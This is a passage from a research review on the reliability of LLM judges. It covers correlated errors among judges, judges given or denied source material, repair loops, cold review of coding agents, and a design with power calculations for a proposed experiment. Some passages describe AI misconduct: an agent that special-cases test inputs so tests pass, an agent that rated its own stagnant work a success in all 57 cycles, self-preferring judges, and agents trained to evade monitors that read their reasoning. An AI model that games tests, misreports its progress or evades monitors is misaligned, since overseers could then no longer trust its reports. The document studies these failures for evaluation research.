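The best recent measurement of how independent judges are is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If this correlation held for a judge and a producer that were each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, the judge would miss 51% of the producer's errors, so the second row of the tax example is realistic.

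Judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. In the tax example, switching families would cut the share of missed errors only from about 55% to 51%. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would miss 68% of each other's errors. Similarly, Andrade and colleagues found that a Gemini judge approved failed runs equally often whether the agent used a Gemini model or GPT-4o.

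A panel of judges has the same difficulty. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

For the nine judges this gives 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. It would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

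Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with most people about an ambiguous sentence hasn't necessarily made an error. Kohli addressed this with a second task, in which judges chose the better of two responses and each pair had a fixed correct choice. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, yet the average correlation between judges was 0.44, and the nine judges were again worth about two independent votes. Using judges from different model families helped more on this task, where correlations were 0.11 higher within families than between them. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and correlations among newer ones could be higher or lower.

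*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for shared errors on factual claims that the researchers had corrupted. A whole panel of judges can miss the same false claim, so the method doesn't treat agreement as proof. It then checks approvals with a high risk of shared error against evidence, which can expose claims the panel missed.

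## What a judge misses when it is shown too little

If the producer and the judge share a false belief, only evidence from outside both of them will expose it. A developer who hides the producer's account from the judge therefore has to avoid hiding that evidence too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho measured what happens when a judge lacks such evidence. They used seven public datasets and varied whether the judge saw the material that the output had to conform to.

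The "informed" judge had the source material, such as the retrieved passages or the news article, and the "blind" judge did not. Both made cold reads, because neither saw the producer's conversation or reasoning. In two of the experiments, the blind judge also lacked the task, so it graded a response without seeing the instruction, or a worked solution without seeing the maths problem. The results therefore show that judges grade worse without the evidence, but not how withholding the producer's reasoning affects them.

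### Judging without the source material

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge model shown only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

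Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a better model did not make up for the missing document. On a different dataset, Opus without the source scored below a mid-priced judge that had it.

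The researchers explain this with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. A judge can't distinguish between two situations that give it the same input, such as a successful and a failed run that end in the same screenshot. Similarly, to a judge that hasn't seen the passages, an answer that says "the passages don't give a cost" reads the same whether or not they do. A judge's general knowledge can partly make up for the missing information, and three judges are too few to establish how well a stronger model could do this.

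Missing source material does not necessarily make a judge lenient. In another test, the judge looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained one. A sentence counts as approved in the table if the judge did not flag it, and the last two columns are calculated from the approval rates.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) | d' | c |
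|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A person's summary of the same article | 5 | 15 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| The article | 16 | 69 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The article and the person's summary | 7 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the article, the judge missed few errors because it objected to almost everything. Hiding the article lowered the false approval rate but also cut d' by more than half, so that rate alone is misleading. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hiding an explanation made the judges stricter but barely changed their average d'.

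When the judge did not have the document, it wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims in the set of 1,100, compared with 15% when it did. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that it also approved more of the unsupported claims, about 40–44% without the document and 26–30% with it.

Showing the judge the source did not always help much. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge could not make good use of so much text. For translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it saw the original sentence.

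### Context that makes a judge worse

The second and fourth rows of the table show the effect of a reference answer, which many developers already have for each test question and might give the judge in place of the source. The reference here was a summary written by a person. Giving the judge only this summary was no better than giving it nothing, and adding the summary to the article undid most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the summary as the standard and faulted true sentences that the summary didn't mention.

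Reference answers helped on factual questions with a single correct answer, as they had in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and answer, 0.852 when it also saw relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the background knowledge. A reference seems to help when it is the only acceptable answer and to hurt when it is one of many.

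Other additions also led the judge to report errors that weren't there. With a document that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without any document and 7.5 with the right one. On the factual questions, it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone, and 54% when it also saw the question but not the background knowledge. The judge may have thought of its own answer to the question and marked against that, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

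### How much of the source is enough

A judge doesn't need every detail of its source material. It can work from an extract or summary as long as that doesn't erase a difference that matters to the verdict. Kumar and colleagues state this formally. Let w be the full source material, h(w) the version the judge receives, and a(y, w) whether output y is acceptable given w. The shortened version is adequate if, for any two sources w and w′,

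h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y

If a judge sees a version of the source that leaves out the price range, it can't tell whether the claim "the cost cannot be determined" is correct. The claim is correct only if the full source gives no price, and the shortened version looks the same either way.

To find out how much of the source a judge needs, the researchers gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim. These made up 11% of the source, yet the judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When the judge received everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled.

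This result comes from a single run on 166 answers, and a small language model decided which complaints matched the marked errors. The result also depends on choosing the right sentences. A developer who wants to save money this way should not let the producer choose them, because a producer that has overlooked a passage will probably leave it out.

Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, with only a half-point drop in the share of errors found. A cold judge that has the source can easily follow this rule.

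### Acting on the judge's complaints

Many systems send a judge's complaints back to the producer, which revises its work. Kumar and colleagues built such a loop for factual questions, grade-school maths problems, and instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and small open-weight models revised their own responses. Automatic checks then scored the revisions, so no judge's bias could affect the scoring.

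| | Instructions: requirements met (%) | Factual questions: correct (%) | Maths problems: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Revised on the blind judge's reports | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Revised on the informed judge's reports | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Revised on the checking program's reports | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On the instructions, producers did worse with the blind judge's reports than with no report. Those that received the reports fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, while those told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the producers broke the other 146 while editing something else. Over three rounds on a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

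Agreement bias can't explain this damage, because the judge complained too much. If a judge only accepts or rejects work, a false complaint delays good work, but in a repair loop the producer may ruin that work by trying to fix it.

The researchers also ran a more realistic version of the test, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording. This resembles a system whose developer puts such rules in a system prompt and forgets to pass them to the judge. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same result. When the judge saw no instructions at all, the loss on the same sample was 10.1 points, but acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced it to 3.8.

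The other two tasks give weaker support. On the factual questions, the blind judge had the question and lacked only the background knowledge. Its reports lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but just telling the producer to revise lowered it by 3.0, and the difference is too small to tell the two effects apart. On the maths problems, the instruction to revise did the most harm, and producers turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Huang and colleagues had also found that models lost accuracy when they reconsidered their answers without outside feedback.

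Access to the source did not guarantee useful reports either. On the instructions, the informed judge's advantage over a bare request to revise was small, and it reversed on the smaller sample. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead, its reports raised the scores on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, if it had the source material, and lowered all three if it did not. Missing material therefore did harm with both judges, but the benefit of supplying it depended on the judge.

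### Where the theory failed

Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Ashby argued that a regulator can never fully succeed if it detects only errors, after they occur, and not their causes. A judge that sees only the output would be this kind of regulator.

The measured differences are better evidence than the theory. The researchers tested 81 of their 83 predictions, and only 32 met their targets, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions failed. In four cases, the theory implied that a measure of information or variety would correlate with the results across questions, with minimum correlations of 0.15 to 0.30, but the actual correlations were between −0.10 and 0.02. The predictions that succeeded were mostly simple contrasts,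 such as that a judge does better with the source than without it, which people could easily predict without a theory of regulation. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the predictions were written.

### Evidence in the producer's reasoning

These experiments show that a judge needs the source material. The producer's reasoning may also contain evidence, especially of misconduct. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's checkout code can't find the bug, so it adds a special case for the one order the tests use. A judge that doesn't see the agent's reasoning might take the patch for a clumsy but honest fix. If that reasoning includes "this will at least get the test to pass", a monitor that reads it has a much clearer sign of cheating.

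OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors detected an agent's misbehaviour more easily when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs. This is the best argument against hiding everything the producer wrote, though it concerns misconduct and not ordinary mistakes. An agent that mistakenly treats a false tax rule as true will show no doubt in its reasoning, and a judge that reads that reasoning may accept the rule too.

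The evidence is mixed for ordinary mistakes. Sun and colleagues' judges were slightly less accurate without the agent's reasoning. Seeing the full record helped Zhang and colleagues' critic in some comparisons and hurt it in others. Working notes may record a doubt that a judge can use, but plausible explanations made most of Cai and colleagues' judges more lenient.

Reasoning is also evidence that the producer controls. Baker and colleagues showed that training can teach an agent to get around a monitor that reads its reasoning (cited in Park and Choi, 2026, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*). A developer could still use both kinds of check, with a cold judge assessing the work and a separate monitor reading the reasoning for signs of misconduct, and neither seeing the other's verdict. Setia and colleagues caught more harmful runs by combining two judges in a similar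 way, one that read the agent's record and one that inspected only what the agent left behind.

### Evaluators outside the session

Some systems give the judge more evidence while withholding the producer's account. Park and Choi propose an evaluator that runs as a separate scheduled process and never reads the agent's conversation. It checks the production database, the version history, web traffic and a log that nobody can overwrite. If the outside numbers haven't changed and the agent has no valid evidence of progress, such as a saved code change or a live page, the evaluator writes a rejection that the agent must read before its next cycle.

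The idea came from an agent that ran a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own progress. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

Park and Choi tested the idea under controlled conditions by having an agent edit a website's sign-up pages over six cycles. A simulator that the agent could not see used four features of the site, such as the page size and the number of steps, to calculate how many visitors would sign up. Three kinds of evaluator decided whether to keep each change, and each kind ran three times.

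| Evaluator | Harmful changes accepted | Improvements accepted | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 87 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 0 | All | 113 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the published rates. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims carried no information about which changes worked. The stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its approval rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c near zero, which means that it had trouble telling which changes would work but was not lenient. In one case it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, but they made the page larger, and sign-ups fell by 23.

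In a second task, the evaluators knew the requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, and could check the files against them. The same judge accepted every useful change and no useless ones. Its earlier mistakes therefore came mainly from missing information, although 18 decisions is a small sample and the two tasks differ in other ways.

The evaluator in the third row has a perfect score by definition, because it accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. The full design, in which a model investigates a database, remains untested. Park and Choi also never removed the agent's summary from the judge's input, so the pilot measures the value of outside evidence but not the value of hiding the summary. Outside evidence can also mislead. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted the change as an improvement, but the judge rejected it because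 it would bring in unverified accounts, and many shop owners would agree with the judge.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter separation to the evaluation of assistants that answer questions about meetings. In this Microsoft system, one agent plans which kinds of question might expose an assistant's weaknesses, another writes the questions, and a judge scores the answers. The judge receives only the meeting transcript, the question and the answer, so it reads cold but still has the source material.

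The barrier mainly guards against a bias in the other direction. The planning agent chooses questions because it expects the assistant to fail on them, and a judge that knew this might see failures that aren't there. Khairy and colleagues tested five variations of the system, but none removed the barrier, so its effect on the judge is unknown. On 90 held-out answers, the judge found 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures. The expected ratings came from three separate judges that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so these figures measure agreement with another model more than accuracy. The judge also came from the same model family as one of the assistants, so the barrier would not stop it from sharing that assistant's errors.

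### What developers of coding agents recommend

One Anthropic guide recommends that a fresh reviewer check Claude Code's work, seeing only the changes and the stated criteria, "not the reasoning that produced the change". It says a fresh context improves review because the model won't be biased towards code it has just written. It cites no measurement for either point. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also recommends an independent check before saving a change, to catch problems that familiarity with the code might hide.

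The guide for Claude Code also advises users to have the agent show its test output, or the command it ran and the result, instead of just asserting that the work succeeded. A reviewer could receive that evidence without the agent's commentary, but would still have to trust that the agent had run the right tests.

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes the most direct claim for cold review. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that review works best when the coding agent and the reviewing agent share no context beforehand. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so readers can't tell how much the separation adds. Part of Yan's explanation also concerns context length rather than agreement. The coding agent's context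 is long after hours of work, and models tend to reason less well over long contexts.

Cognition's reviewer starts without the specification, so it can question instructions that the coder accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The results on missing requirements suggest that such a reviewer will also raise many false complaints. Cognition deals with this by having the coding agent filter the findings, using the context it has about what the user wants. This may work less well for some models, since the producers in Kumar and colleagues' loop still acted on complaints that contradicted instructions they could see. Filtering also lets the model that wrote the code decide which findings to dismiss, and Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias when models judged their own work. Yan says that the filtering needed dedicated prompting but does not report how many real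 bugs the coder dismisses.

An Anthropic engineer's post about building whole applications with several agents is more cautious. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and moving the evaluation to a separate agent helped but did not remove the leniency by itself. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise its prompt several times before its verdicts seemed reasonable. In the first version of the full system, the evaluator clicked through the running application and checked the state of its database. Before each stage, the evaluator and the agent doing the work also agreed on what would count as finished, much as Andrade and colleagues had judges set a standard before they saw a run. That version cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. With a newer model, the engineer dropped the stages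 and moved the evaluation to a single pass at the end. These are the engineer's observations, not results from a controlled test.

Some developers publish other measurements. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that a system of several reviewing agents raised the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. That share can rise whether or not the comments are correct.

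*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at OpenAI between a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines and one that could also read the whole repository and run code. People rated each reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The reviewer with repository access found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading the repository from that of running code, and it didn't test whether hiding the author's reasoning helps. It does suggest that a cold reviewer shown only the changed lines will make some complaints about code it couldn't see.

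## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most comparisons of cold and informed reads change several things at once. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, for example, every reviewer from another developer also worked in a fresh session, so Song couldn't tell whether a new model and a new context reinforce each other. Song calls for an experiment that varies the producer, the judge and the context independently. No published or registered study appears to have done this with outputs whose correctness was already known.

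### Five explanations and what each predicts

An informed judge may approve wrong work because it anchors on the producer's reasoning. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), one open-weight model answered a question and another read the full answer, then kept or corrected it. On questions that the reviewer got right alone and the producer got wrong, stronger reviewers gave the right answer only 40% of the time after reading the producer's answer, and weaker reviewers 17%. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which means counting the primes up to 31. Qwen3 8B alone correctly counted 11. After reading a solution whose list of primes stopped at 29, it wrote down the correct limit but copied the short list and answered 10.

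The judge may also treat the work as its own, as Khullar and colleagues found when a patch appeared in the judge's own turn.

A third possibility is that the judge shares the producer's errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models and found that programs by the same model were more likely to fail together than programs by different models. Shared errors can explain why a cold judge still approves wrong work, and they can hide the benefit of a cold read on the tasks they affect. They can't explain why an informed judge approves more work than a cold one, because the judge has the same false belief in both reads.

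The context may instead give the judge relevant information that justifies some of the extra approvals. Information can also lead to more rejections. For *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted defects in 47 software design documents and wrote a conversation to go with each. In one conversation, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. The reviewer model caught 98.3% of such conflicts when it saw the conversation and 0.2% when it did not. When the document left out an agreed decision, the model caught the omission 94.8% of the time with the conversation and 62.4% without it.

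Finally, a long context may make the judge less capable. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models maths problems one piece at a time. Keeping a model's earlier replies in the conversation lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral 7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Those replies contained premature answers as well as adding length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Farrag found little sign of the problem in review. On 15 documents, lengthening the conversation from about 2,000 words to 10,000 lowered detection of omitted decisions by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval from 11.3 lower to 2.5 higher).

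Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Hide the explanation or session | Use a less related judge | Move the work from the assistant's turn to the user's | Add irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | False approvals fall | The fall is similar for every judge | No change | No change |
| Treating the work as its own | No change if the work stays in the same turn | The leniency disappears | False approvals fall | No change |
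| Shared errors | No change | False approvals fall | No change | No change |
| Relevant information | d' falls | The fall is similar for every judge | No change | No change |
| Long context | d' rises, mostly when the whole session goes | Depends on how well the judge handles long texts | No change | d' falls |

Several explanations may hold at once, so the experiment has to vary all the factors together.

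### Factors and controls

The main experiment would cross three factors:

- Context: the output with its task and source material; the same plus the producer's explanation; or the same plus the full session.
- Judge: the producer's own model, another model from the same family, or a model from another developer.
- Placement: the work appears in the judge's own (assistant) turn or in the user's turn.

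This gives 18 combinations. Putting the full session in the user's turn reproduces the copied transcript that Khullar and colleagues recommend. Another model's work in the assistant's turn is off-policy, and comparing it with the judge's own work in the same turn would show whether the turn alone is enough to produce leniency. Some judges will deny having written the other model's work. Khullar and colleagues left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, but a new experiment should count and report such denials, since a judge that denies authorship may also be less prone to the bias.

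The experiment needs at least two producers from different developers, and each must judge both its own work and the other's. If Claude wrote every output and was more easily persuaded by explanations than GPT, that difference could be mistaken for a preference for its own work. *GAUGE* (2026) shows how to remove such differences between judges. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and that this gap was 0.75 points larger on a seven-point scale than the gap for other agents.

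The task and source material must be identical in every condition. If the user states a requirement only in conversation, the experimenter has to copy it into the task, or the cold judge can't detect violations of it. Labels must match too, because in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, marking which restaurant each review described cut the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by about two-thirds.

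Each control replaces the producer's explanation or session with something that resembles it in one respect:

| Added to the cold read | If it affects verdicts as much as the real context |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text as long as the explanation or the session | Length is responsible |
| A vacuous explanation, like the one Cai and colleagues used | The appearance of reasoning is responsible |
| An explanation written for a different answer to the same task | Having an explanation matters more than whether it fits |

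For the shop's checkout bug, the third control might pair a note about a rounding fix with a patch that removes a duplicate call. A careful judge should become more suspicious because the note doesn't match the patch.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a similar control when small models repaired their own code. One version of the prompt contained facts about the task, and the other contained the same number of generic bullet points. 22 repairs succeeded only with the facts, and 7 only with the generic text. The two versions didn't match exactly in length or vocabulary, so a new experiment should at least equalise the number of tokens.

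Each judge should also solve every task alone in a separate session. Researchers could then tell whether a judge that accepted a wrong answer made the same error itself or solved the task correctly but still agreed with the producer. They should also record how predictable each output is to the judge, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does, to check whether familiar wording explains any preference.

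### Natural errors and reliable labels

The outputs should contain errors that the producers made naturally, because a planted error usually has no sincere argument behind it. Software tests or machine-checked proofs should determine which outputs are wrong, so that the answer key doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. When a model judges its own work, it must be the exact version that produced that work.

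The labels need an audit. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated an earlier study in which reviewers seemed to reject 41.9% of correct programs, and found that some of the rejected programs had been wrongly labeled correct. On audited programs, the rate was 10.6% with the simplest prompt.

In the same study, reviewers approved only 1.0% of the wrong programs. A cold read can hardly improve on that, so the experiment needs tasks on which judges make this mistake often. If researchers keep the outputs that an informed judge approved in one run, some of those approvals will have happened by chance, and the judge will look better in the next run whatever it is shown. Researchers should therefore use a separate pilot run to select the outputs. Farrag handled a similar problem by selecting defects that a reviewer had missed in two runs and scoring only the third.

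Each judge should give at least three verdicts per output in each condition. In *GAUGE*, agent rankings from five runs of the same GPT judge had an average correlation of only 0.74 between runs, and the lowest was 0.52. Repeated verdicts on one output are not independent, so the analysis should treat the output as the unit, as Chen and colleagues did with each restaurant task.

The researchers should publicly register the hypotheses, exclusions and decision rules before collecting any verdicts. Recent studies have come close to this. Farrag froze the design but had only a local timestamp to show for it, and Şenol fixed the analysis of the longer study before calculating any results, but after 25,039 of its 54,000 model calls.

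### What to measure

Let F be the false approval rate. The main quantities for each judge are:

change in false approval = F(informed) − F(cold)

change in d' = d'(informed) − d'(cold)

change in c = c(informed) − c(cold)

A positive change in false approval means that the context made the judge approve more wrong work. The interaction between context and judge identity is:

interaction = change in false approval for the producer's own model − change in false approval for another developer's model

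A positive interaction means the context sways the producer's own model more than the other model. Averaging over two producers that judge each other's work cancels out any general difference in how easily the two judges are swayed.

Averages across judges can hide opposite reactions, as Guerra and colleagues found, so researchers should also report the results for each judge. Collecting a confidence rating with every verdict would let them calculate AUROC, which, according to *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, requires no assumption about the shape of the two distributions.

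The judge should approve or reject the work, not rewrite it. When Qwen3 8B reviewed and corrected maths answers by Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Zhang and Shrestha found that Qwen3 8B working alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the two models together. Most of the apparent benefit of review came from the stronger model's own ability.

### How many wrong outputs the experiment needs

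Suppose an informed judge approves 40% of wrong outputs and a cold judge approves 30%. Both judge the same outputs, and 20% of the verdicts change: 15% from approval to rejection and 5% the other way. At 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of wrong outputs is:

n = [(1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √(0.20 − 0.10²)) / 0.10]²

n = [(0.877 + 0.367) / 0.10]² ≈ 155

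The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Connor published this formula in 1987. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* provides code for it, and entering 0.15 and 0.05 gives the same answer. If each condition used different outputs, the experiment would need about 356 outputs per condition.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent and that the researchers make a single two-sided comparison. A one-sided test would need only 122 outputs, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* considers such a test reasonable when the hypothesis has a direction. A one-sided test would be a mistake here because context made some judges stricter in earlier experiments. The number of outputs needed also depends on the choice of test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version needs at most three more pairs than the standard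 test, while the exact conditional version needs considerably more.

The number of outputs needed also depends on how often verdicts change. If 30% of them changed, detecting the same ten-point fall would require 234 outputs. If judges approved only 1% of wrong outputs, detecting a fall to 0.5% would require about 2,200, even if only 0.7% of the verdicts changed.

An interaction half as large, 5 points, is much harder to detect. Suppose that hiding the context lowers false approval by 10 points for the producer's own model and by 5 points for another developer's. If 20% of each judge's verdicts change, and the two judges' changes are independent, the variances add:

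(0.20 − 0.10²) + (0.20 − 0.05²) = 0.3875

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3875 / 0.05² ≈ 1,215

That is almost eight times as many outputs, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed and comparing two changes instead of measuring one roughly doubles it again. If the judges tend to change their verdicts on the same outputs, with a correlation of 0.3, about 850 outputs would be enough.

Measuring d' also requires correct outputs. Suppose the informed judge approves 85% of them. If the cold judge is merely stricter, true approval should fall to about 78% when false approval falls from 40% to 30%, leaving d' at 1.3. If true approval stays at 85%, d' rises by 0.27. Detecting that rise takes about 350 correct and 350 incorrect outputs, assuming 10% of the verdicts on correct outputs change.

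| Question | Wrong outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Does false approval fall from 40% to 30%? | 155 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold for testing three judges | 207 |
| Does d' rise by 0.27? | About 350, plus 350 correct ones |
| Is any change in false approval smaller than 5 points? | About 690 |
| Does the change differ by 5 points between judges? | About 1,200 |

The fourth row gives the number of outputs needed to rule out a meaningful effect. With 155 outputs and no real effect, the 95% interval would still extend about 7 points in either direction. The figure of 690 assumes that 20% of verdicts change and that the true difference is zero.

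A producer that is wrong on 30% of its tasks would have to attempt about 520 tasks to supply 155 wrong outputs, and about 4,000 to supply 1,200. A producer that is wrong on 10% would have to attempt about 12,000 to supply 1,200, so finding enough hard tasks with reliable tests may be the main obstacle. Only the main comparison, between cold reads and reads with the explanation, needs all 1,200 wrong outputs. With the controls, there are 30 combinations of judge and condition, and most could use 350 outputs of each kind. With three runs each, the experiment would need nearly 80,000 verdicts.

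### Parts that recent studies already cover

Farrag's study includes the closest comparison of contexts. The same model reviewed each document in a fresh session, either alone or with the conversation. The prompt presented that conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. For defects visible in the document itself, such as a claim that there were ten events above a list of twelve, the reviewer found 87.5% with the conversation and 88.4% without it. The conversation didn't make the reviewer overlook these defects. But Farrag had planted them, so the conversation contained no argument for them, and the reviewer hadn't really taken part in it. The reviewer listed faults without approving or rejecting the documents, so the study has no false approval rates.

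*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested cold reads by different judges, using newer models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Revealing the authors reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. This is strong evidence that hiding the author doesn't remove self-preference in current models. The study had no answer key, though, so it can't show whether the judges were approving their own mistakes or just preferring their own style.

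Self-preference was much weaker in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), where judges marked answers to visual puzzles using rubrics and reference answers. Adjusted for each judge's overall leniency, Claude Opus 5's scores were 0.44 points lower than expected for its own answers and 1.09 points higher for those of its relative, Claude Fable 5. The tasks differ, but a reference answer probably leaves a judge less room to favour itself. The judges in the new experiment should therefore not see the answer key, although the researchers need one.

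*Who Should Verify?* (2026) covers informed reads by other models. Four models, including Haiku 5.5, answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions and reviewed one another's answers, each shown with a short justification, for 24,000 reviews in total. Because every model also answered alone, the data can show when a reviewer abandoned a correct answer. Having the models also review answers without the justification, and review their own answers, would fill in several of the missing conditions with little extra work.

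Song's results suggest a complication for judges from another developer. About 9% of their false alarms reflected the reviewer's own training, mostly claims that a real feature or tool of the producer's developer did not exist. A judge can therefore reject more work because its training did not cover the other developer's products. Source material that covers recent products would reduce this problem, and the true approval rate would show how much of it remained.

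### Results that would confirm, weaken or refute the claim

The researchers have to decide in advance what size of change is too small to matter. Farrag treated results that differed by less than 15 percentage points as equivalent, but by that standard a fall in false approval from 40% to 30% would count as no difference. A margin of 5 points, or one wrong output in 20, is more useful.

The results would support the claim that a cold read reduces agreement bias if, for most judges and both producers, hiding the explanation or session lowered false approval by at least 5 points and the 95% interval excluded zero. The irrelevant and vacuous texts would also have to leave false approval nearly unchanged. If d' rose as well, the cold read would have made the judges better at telling correct work from incorrect work.

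Other patterns would weaken the claim:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| False approvals fall but d' and AUROC don't change | The cold judge is only stricter, and a different approval threshold could achieve the same |
| False approvals fall only when the work leaves the assistant's turn | Copying the whole transcript into a new session would work as well |
| False approvals fall only for the producer's own model | A cold read helps with self-review but adds little when another model is the judge |
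| Irrelevant text raises false approvals as much as the real session | A shorter context helps, whatever it leaves out |
| False approvals fall only on tasks the judge can solve alone | A cold read catches slips but not shared misconceptions |

The claim would fail if the whole 95% interval for the change in false approval lay within 5 points of zero for most judges, or if cold judges approved more wrong work than informed ones. A fall in d' would count against cold reads even if false approvals also fell, because the judge would have lost information it needed. If some judges improved and others got worse, the results would support no general claim about cold reads, and each developer would have to test their own judge.
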